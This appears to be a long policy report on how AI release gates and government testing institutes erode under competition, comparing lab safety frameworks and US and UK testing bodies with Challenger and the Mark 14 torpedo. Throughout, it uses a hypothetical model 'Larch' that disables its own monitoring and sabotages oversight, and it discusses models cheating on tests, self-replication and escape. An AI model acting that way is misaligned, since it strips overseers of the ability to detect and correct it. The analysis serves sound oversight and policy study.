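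OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it would let an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen.

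Under OpenAI's rules, Critical models need safeguards even during development. In 2025 the company hadn't worked out what those safeguards should be, so the rule was to "halt further development" until it had. The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra.

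OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends safeguards for each model. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for misalignment. OpenAI treats a model's tendency to undermine safeguards as a research topic, and that tendency affects a release only if the model is already rated High or Critical in another area. If Larch sabotaged its monitoring but was mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research, the framework alone wouldn't block its release.

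Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a "critical capability level", and internal councils review the response. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains how dangerous its models are and why their benefits justify the danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term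 Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being risky too.

The people who apply these rules can also help change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company published nine versions of the rules between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

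### Exits for a race

The Decoder reported that under the April 2025 revision of its safety framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have exposed the world to the danger, so its own precautions would prevent less harm. It must first confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other company's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

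The clause is a waiver as this report uses the term, and the public announcement makes it better than a quiet exception. But the least careful company sets the minimum, so if a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is stricter. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its adjustment adds to the risk. Google DeepMind gave itself similar discretion in February 2025, when it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

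Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next risk level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The uncertain evidence made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act, at a time when US policy had turned towards competitiveness. Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. It cited the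 research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge without an emergency, because of a problem it expected.

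The obvious objection to the repeal is that a pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, so a pledge withdrawn before then never restrained it much. Anthropic's best reply is that it could have kept the pledge and defined the next set of safeguards so loosely that it could always comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders noticed the repeal, but they might not have noticed a gate that stopped nothing.

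Anthropic still commits to delay in two narrower cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither commitment would have stopped Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, because DeepCent was two months behind and nobody had strong evidence that it was being careful. The commitments don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the takeover scenarios describe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it could decide not to.

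Version 3.0 also introduced public safety goals, which the company grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. The goals may still have some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards.

In November, Anthropic reached a threshold that would have tested the old pledge. The threshold concerns the automation of AI research, and one way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year made training 9 times as effective, a year at double pace would make it 81 times as effective. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future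 models.

Anthropic's old policy would have required adequate safeguards before the company continued. Under the new policy, it plans more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company did delay its next training run and pause general releases that autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though voluntarily.

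### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain how organisations come to accept departures from their own standards. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were meant to seal the joint.

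Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that what the rules allowed had changed over several years. Many people believed instead that the managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule.

The shuttle's original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. They measured the damage, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. Eroded rings on later flights no longer surprised them. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past a primary ring and left soot behind it. On a flight that April, gas burned through a primary ring in a different joint and damaged the backup.

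Each time, the engineers investigated and found an explanation, and they accepted more and more damage. After the April flight, a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, thought the engineers had misread the evidence. He argued that because the design allowed no erosion, any erosion was a sign that something was wrong, even if the ring had material left.

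On the evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters predicted freezing temperatures. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended by telephone that NASA not launch below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA's managers objected, and the evidence for a temperature limit was thin, since gas had also blown past a booster's sealing ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer. About half an hour later, they withdrew the recommendation, although their engineers still opposed the launch.

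Acceptance of damaged O-rings grew gradually, and nobody decided to abandon the original standard. Thiokol's reversal was sudden, and investigators could establish who took part and who signed. But the reversal depended on the earlier gradual change. If NASA had kept to its original standard, it would have grounded the shuttle long before anyone had to argue about launching in the cold. Instead, the engineers had to show that cold would turn an accepted risk into a disaster. They later said they had felt obliged to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The researchers who wanted to turn off Agent-4 faced the same burden of proof.

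### Shorter tests and worse tests

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had days to evaluate a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

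Safety reports were late or missing that spring as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. Both explanations may be fair, but they depend on how the company labels its own product. OpenBrain similarly excluded internal use by defining "deployment" as external.

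Running tasks in parallel can shorten a test without making it worse. If a test consists of 100 separate one-hour tasks, 100 copies of the model can finish it in an hour. OpenAI makes roughly this argument in its framework. Because it releases models more often than before, it wants tests that it can run quickly and in large numbers, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. The argument fails for problems that take time to appear, since a thousand one-day tests won't reveal that Larch starts to disable its monitoring on day 20.

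A test can also take plenty of time and still be poor. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reviews its first year under the policy and admits that some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and counting the best attempt. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 20% of attempts. It looks fairly weak if testers give it one try, but an attacker who lets it try ten times will succeed about 89% of the time if the attempts are independent. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

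In the same review, Anthropic says that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that the delay improved the quality of the tests. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension was sensible, but standards also erode this way, when a company misses a limit for a good reason and then relaxes it.

The testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is more worrying, because the model helped to repair its own tests and Anthropic relied on judgements that it called more subjective than it would like. But Anthropic published its sabotage report on the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic added a safeguard when its usual test became less informative, whereas NASA waived its own constraint and kept flying.

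### Learning or lowering the bar?

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, which can be checked for the pattern that Vaughan found. In October 2024, the company decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, because it now thought the level of ability it had originally chosen wasn't dangerous enough to need them. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

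Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again on July 8. The July revision clarified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. A week later, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold anyway. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

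Anthropic would call these changes learning. It wrote the first policy in 2023, when language models mostly answered questions, and some of its early thresholds were probably wrong. But NASA's engineers also thought they were learning. They had more data on O-rings after every flight, and they concluded from their calculations that the design could tolerate damage nobody had planned for.

One way to tell the difference is to check whether the rules get stricter as well as looser. Anthropic's rules have done both. The company added new thresholds in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The record across the industry is also mixed. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI said it would deal with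 the problem through its rules for users. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

Timing is a better test of why a company changed a threshold. If no model was anywhere near the threshold, the company was probably correcting a mistake, but if a model was about to cross it, that model's results may have influenced the change. Anthropic said on February 10, 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research. Two weeks later, it dropped its pledge to pause. It says openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Its reasons may still be right, but they deserve more scrutiny than they would have in 2023.

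### A decision or a drift?

If an emergency removes a release gate, the record should contain a dated decision by someone with authority, and the gate should return once the crisis passes. If the gate erodes gradually, the record should instead contain a series of small changes made for technical reasons, with no decision to abandon the standard and no return to the old level.

| Change | Who decided, and when | Emergency? | Best description |
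|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's week of testing | No known decision to lower the standard; launch in May 2024 | No | Possible erosion |
| Anthropic's testing interval, from three months to six | Anthropic, in its October 2024 policy | No | One small step of possible erosion |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic, in its February 2026 policy | No, though it expected a race | Open repeal |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, if used | OpenAI, which must announce it | A rival's release, which may or may not be one | Waiver |

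None of these changes is a suspension. The most important one, the end of Anthropic's pledge, isn't a good example of gradual erosion either, because the company made it openly and on a particular date. The change also has no end date, so the pledge won't return automatically when competition eases, whereas a suspension would at least have raised the question of when to restore it.

The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because Anthropic publishes the changes to its rules, so anyone can trace them. A company that never promised to pause, or that revises its rules in private, has no such record to criticise. The public knows about GPT-4o's short testing period mainly because employees talked to reporters.

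The record also doesn't show how company rules would fare in an emergency, since none of these changes happened in one. Challenger suggests that gradual and sudden failures can combine. A company might spend years accepting slightly shorter tests and slightly weaker evidence. If a few executives then had to decide in one evening whether to approve Larch while the electricity grid was failing, they could approve it without breaking any rule the company still followed.

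## Government testing institutes and their turn to national security

Executives who had one evening to decide about Larch would have to rely mostly on their own company's tests. The American and British governments each run an institute that could give a second opinion, but neither institute has ever had the power to stop a release. Both opened in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

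### Dropping "safety" from the name

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government wanted it to focus on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech.

The US AI Safety Institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that a draft press release gave the agency largely the same responsibilities. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.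 In the same announcement, it directed the center to make sure AI systems met national security standards. Lutnick had said in May that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports.

Much of the work carried over. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. It would still test models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new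 name.

Despite its new mission, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, probably because it leaves out a government loan that gives CAISI another $5 million this year.

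### Five developers and more than 40 evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024, under President Biden. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

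By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and participation by experts from other agencies. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it, so testers need these versions to find out what a thief could do with the weights, or what a customer could do after getting around the refusals.

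The agreements give government testers better access than most outsiders get, but no authority over what developers do with the findings. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer told of a problem can fix it or release the model anyway.

Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

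### Changes at the American center in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director of CAISI in April. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. He was out four days later, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

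His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. An official said the appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

In June, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed sources, who also said the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Testing continued internally. Some officials were upset that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was exerting more influence over the process, and they thought the order gave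 a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

The halt wasn't complete, because CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. But in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had already objected to the halt, arguing that published research helps American companies build better models and benchmarks.

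CAISI also had little say in the government's decision that summer to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days beforehand, and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. In July, the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, and left CAISI off the list of participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

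The center changed its name for the second time in the autumn, after Trump's September order on terminology, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

A more important change may be under way in who directs the staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the ongoing conversations. The accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources,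 and the White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the center.

NIST lists a CAISSI paper on how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation, so AP's further claim that the center had stopped publishing its research is slightly too strong. Congress may develop its own sources of information in the meantime. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new group of more than two dozen House members who plan to assess the causes of AI incidents themselves.

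### Which tests bear on loss of control?

To judge the risk of loss of control, testers need to know whether a system could get away from the people running it and whether it would try. Hacking tests help show whether it could, since it might have to break out of a secured computer or steal its own weights, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would try.

The table compares four relevant kinds of test with the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

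| What the test measures | Why it matters for Larch | Place in CAISSI's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Larch could use it to escape | Named as a focus |
| Ability to copy itself and keep running elsewhere | Switching off the original would no longer stop Larch | Not named |
| Covert, malicious behaviour | Larch disables its own monitoring | Named only for adversaries' systems |
| Cheating on tests | Larch could pass without doing the task properly | Not named, but CAISSI has published research on it |

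The third row is the strangest because, applied to *AI 2027*, its mandate would require CAISI to look for hidden sabotage in DeepCent's models but not specifically in OpenBrain's.

The mandate tells the center to focus on risks "such as" hacking and weapons, which doesn't rule out testing for others. Paul Christiano, who was the center's head of AI safety in July, once led OpenAI's work on alignment and is unlikely to have overlooked misalignment. CAISI may well test American models for it. But if it does so without publishing, nobody outside can tell how good the tests are or whether they have stopped.

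Any such tests would also have to cover how an agent reaches its results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act. Older methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake made along the way. A tester who checked only that Larch had finished its long jobs would not notice that it had switched off its monitoring.

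Britain's institute kept working on loss of control. In April 2025, two months after it changed its name, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. It has since reported on agents that take actions nobody authorized.

### Did the security mission weaken the testers?

The case against the American changes is that they weakened independent review when no emergency justified it. Officials removed a director over his previous employer, stopped most of the center's public reports, and began to bring its staff closer to the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and executive discretion, and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Other critics fear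 that the center could soften its findings to please the technology industry.

The security mission also had advantages. It gave an administration that disliked AI regulation a reason to keep the center, and CAISI signed agreements with three more developers after the change. Some people think that working closer to the president would make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This view has some merit, since the White House largely decided what happened to Fable and CAISI's testers had little influence there. A White House official gave a similar reason for moving the three officials, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

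The claim about access has the most support, although the mission only partly explains that access. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed up before Trump took office, and OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger center. The claim about money has mostly not been borne out so far. A bill to put CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, would raise its funding to $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that much. The office has had more political protection than the people in it, as two directors left within about three months.

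Britain's institute is the best reason to doubt that a security mission has to weaken a tester. It made the same turn four months earlier, but it kept testing for loss of control and kept publishing. It also has close ties to the security services and political leaders. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, is a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

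The harm in Washington seems to have come more from officials' control over who ran CAISI and what it could publish than from the word "security". They could have used that control under the old name too. But two institutes are a small sample, and the British government has less at stake because most of the models its testers examine belong to American companies. An American official who publishes a bad result may delay a product that the president regards as part of the race with China.

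Private evaluators such as METR can't easily take over the government's testing, because developers can limit their access or stop using them. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter more as more testing becomes classified.

### Redirecting a reviewer

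*AI 2027* came out two months before CAISI was first renamed, and it was roughly right about what the government's testers would focus on. In the story, the officials who see Agent-2 care most about cyberwarfare.

A writer can get those testers out of the way without a war. In 2026, officials asked a director to resign, told the center to stop publishing, and reportedly changed who its staff answered to. These were administrative decisions, made without a new law about the center or a declared emergency. Much of this became public only because unnamed people talked to reporters.

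Suppose that CAISSI tests Larch while the electricity grid is failing and finds the sabotage on day 20. CAISSI's staff report informally to a White House office, where everyone is worried about the grid. That office could demand that the developer hold Larch back, as the administration did with Fable, or it could file the report and say nothing. CAISSI's review was never a release gate, so no gate has been suspended, and in either case the developer may release Larch unless someone finds a legal power to stop it.

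H.R. 9363 would make the center harder to abolish or redirect but would not give it a veto. An earlier draft bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have had the center license private auditors. Developers would have had to hire one but could have ignored its advice. Gottheimer's bill comes closer to a veto, but it assigns the reviews to the NSA. The dangers listed in the bill are cyberattacks and weapons, so a model that was poor at both but had its own goals could pass.

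## Wartime testing: the Mark 14 torpedo and waivers for military AI

Governments have been testing AI models for about three years. The US Navy had been developing torpedoes for about 70 years when it entered the Second World War in December 1941, yet its main submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, failed so often that many captains stopped trusting it. The faults dated from before the war, so they were not a result of wartime pressure to get the torpedo past its testers. The people fighting the war found them.

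### Two live shots

The Mark 14's exploder, the Mark 6, could set off the warhead in two ways. Its contact mechanism fired when the torpedo struck a hull, and its magnetic mechanism fired when the torpedo passed beneath a ship, whose steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field. An explosion under the keel could break a ship in two, so one torpedo might do as much damage as several.

The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons department, began developing the magnetic exploder in 1922 at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. The U.S. Naval Institute dates the first trials to May 26, 1926, after four years of extreme secrecy. The station's staff fired two torpedoes at an old submarine, the L-8. One ran underneath without exploding, and the other sank it. According to War History Online's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal of 1941-43*, this was the exploder's only test with live warheads.

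With one success in two shots, the usual 95% confidence range for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 99%. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* points out that the Bureau later required only a 50% success rate before it moved a radio-controlled fuze from experiment to production, so working half the time was acceptable for an experimental device. But two shots were too few to show that this device worked half the time. They also used an older torpedo, the Mark 10, because the Navy didn't start designing the Mark 14 until 1931.

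Newport ran other tests, but without explosives. In one series near the equator, a cruiser fired about 100 torpedoes that carried instruments. For ordinary trials, the station fitted a light practice head so that the torpedo would float at the end of its run and staff could reuse it. This saved a lot of money, since a Mark 14 cost about $10,000. The Navy once offered a retired destroyer as a target, but the Bureau declined. Under the offer, the Navy forbade live warheads and wanted the Bureau to pay for raising the ship if a torpedo sank it by mistake.

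### Three faults that hid one another

A Mark 14 could sink a ship by hitting its side only if it ran at the right depth, reached the ship without exploding early, and exploded on impact. If each of these went right half the time, one torpedo in eight would work (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). Correcting the depth would raise this to one in four, but three-quarters would still fail, and a captain might reasonably conclude that the repair had done nothing.

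The Mark 14's first problem was that it ran too deep. A torpedo controls its depth with a sensor that measures water pressure. On the Mark 14, fast-moving water lowered the pressure at the sensor, so the torpedo steered deeper than it was set to run. Live warheads also made it run deeper because they were heavier than practice heads. Newport missed the problem partly because the instrument that recorded depth in its trials had the same flaw, so its wrong readings matched the torpedo's.

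In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, the new commander of submarines based in Western Australia, had a net hung in a bay near Albany. A submarine fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25 feet. After two more shots the next day, Lockwood's staff concluded that Mark 14s ran about 11 feet too deep on average. The Bureau disputed the method, so he repeated the test. The Navy officially announced the fault in August, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

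More torpedoes now ran at the right depth, and it became more obvious that the magnetic exploder tended to go off too soon. Through a periscope, an explosion just short of a ship can look like a hit, which may be one reason crews overestimated their success. Defense Media Network reports that American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships. After the war, analysts using Japanese records reduced the count to 109, or about 13 torpedoes for each ship.

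Many captains left port with the magnetic exploder switched on, as their orders required, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land. This was sensible for each crew, but it made it harder for the Navy to judge the device's performance from patrol reports. In June 1943 the Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines to disable the exploder. Submarines in Australia under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to develop it, kept using it for months.

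With the magnetic exploder off, the torpedoes relied on the contact exploder alone. On July 24, 1943, the submarine Tinosa found the Tonan Maru No. 3, a whale factory ship of about 19,000 tons, sailing without an escort. Tinosa's captain, Lawrence Daspit, fired six torpedoes and stopped the ship. He then moved to a textbook position 875 yards away, facing the ship's side, and fired nine more, one at a time, while watching through the periscope. None of the nine exploded. He took his last torpedo home for experts to examine, and they found nothing unusual.

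Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had his officers fire live torpedoes at the cliffs of Kahoolawe, a Hawaiian island. They recovered one that hadn't exploded. They then used a crane to drop dummy warheads with working exploders 90 feet onto a steel plate. The warheads landed at about 45 knots, close to the Mark 14's top speed of 46, so each drop reproduced a direct hit without using up a torpedo. Seven of the first ten exploders failed.

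The sudden stop jammed the firing pin against its guides, so the pin hit the detonator too weakly. When the officers tilted the plate to imitate a glancing blow, about half as many failed. Daspit's nine careful shots had therefore hit at the angle most likely to cause a failure. Workshops in Hawaii made lighter pins, and by mid-October the repair ship Holland had produced enough for every torpedo on submarines leaving Pearl Harbor, according to the Naval Submarine League.

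| Fault | What a captain saw | How the Navy confirmed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 11 feet too deep | A well-aimed torpedo passed under the ship | Net tests, June and July 1942 | New depth calibration, from August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder went off early | An explosion before the torpedo reached the ship | Reports from patrols | Order to switch it off, June 1943 |
| Firing pin jammed | A direct hit with no explosion | Cliff and crane tests, August and September 1943 | Lighter pins, September and October 1943 |

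### Was the war to blame?

The Bureau usually responded to complaints by first blaming the crews for poor aim or maintenance. This was a natural suspicion, since the crews were nervous and in their first battles, and some surely did miss. Secrecy made it harder to tell whether the crews or the torpedo was at fault. The Bureau had written a manual for the magnetic exploder but kept it in a safe, so the crews knew little about the device.

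Scarcity was the better excuse for not testing the torpedoes. In 1937, the Newport factory had 3,000 workers on three shifts but produced only 1.5 torpedoes a day, according to Hackaday (2020). Once the war started, each test shot at a cliff left submarines with one less torpedo to use against ships.

But very few test shots would have been enough to expose the problem. If the contact exploder failed in 70% of direct hits, the chance that all of ten test shots would explode was 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Two shots would have had a 91% chance of producing at least one failure. Ten torpedoes were about a week's production in 1937. The shortage was a reason to test the Mark 14 sooner, because in 1942 a test that used up ten torpedoes and raised the success rate by one percentage point would have produced about 14 more successes (1% of 1,442).

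The release gate for the Mark 14 was ineffective long before the war. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport designed, built and tested the torpedo, and its tests left out the live warhead. No one suspended a test after Pearl Harbor. The torpedo was already in service by then and would have been just as faulty in peacetime, although fewer people would have known about the faults.

The war also gave people with no stake in the torpedo's design a strong reason to test it. Lockwood's officers ran their tests with a net, a cliff and a crane. A former naval officer quoted by the Destroyer History Foundation recalls that the Bureau had its own test programme at Newport and that the officers at Pearl Harbor found their answers independently. Still, correcting all three faults took until the autumn of 1943, about 21 months into the war. The Naval Submarine League concludes that more thorough tests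 with live warheads could have produced a reliable torpedo from the beginning.

An emergency can weaken testing, but it can also reveal that there was little testing to begin with, as it did with the Mark 14. That doesn't make it good policy to release a system early and let its users test it. Crews risked their lives to deliver torpedoes that didn't work, and they had to fight the Bureau for each correction.

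### The waiver for urgent military need

The modern US military has a stricter gate for one kind of AI, autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose current version took effect in January 2023, requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must go through a second review before the military can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

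The officials can refuse approval, so the review is a true release gate, unlike the voluntary federal review of frontier models. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, counts this waiver among the policy's significant loopholes.

The weakness of this waiver is that it can be granted for "urgent military need", which might describe a few unusual requests in peacetime but could describe nearly all of them in a major war. In *AI 2027*, the manufactured weapons scare that speeds up Agent-5's military deployment would probably have qualified.

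Little is known outside the Pentagon about how the gate performs. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had granted waivers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the previous version of the policy, suggests another explanation. The review then had 11 requirements, each needing considerable evidence, and no part of the department had tried to pass it. Such a gate might keep dangerous weapons out, or it might encourage developers to keep a person nominally involved so that their weapon doesn't count as autonomous.

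The category is vague enough to allow this. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The question is becoming more pressing because the military's rules for choosing targets, revised in April 2026, now describe future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

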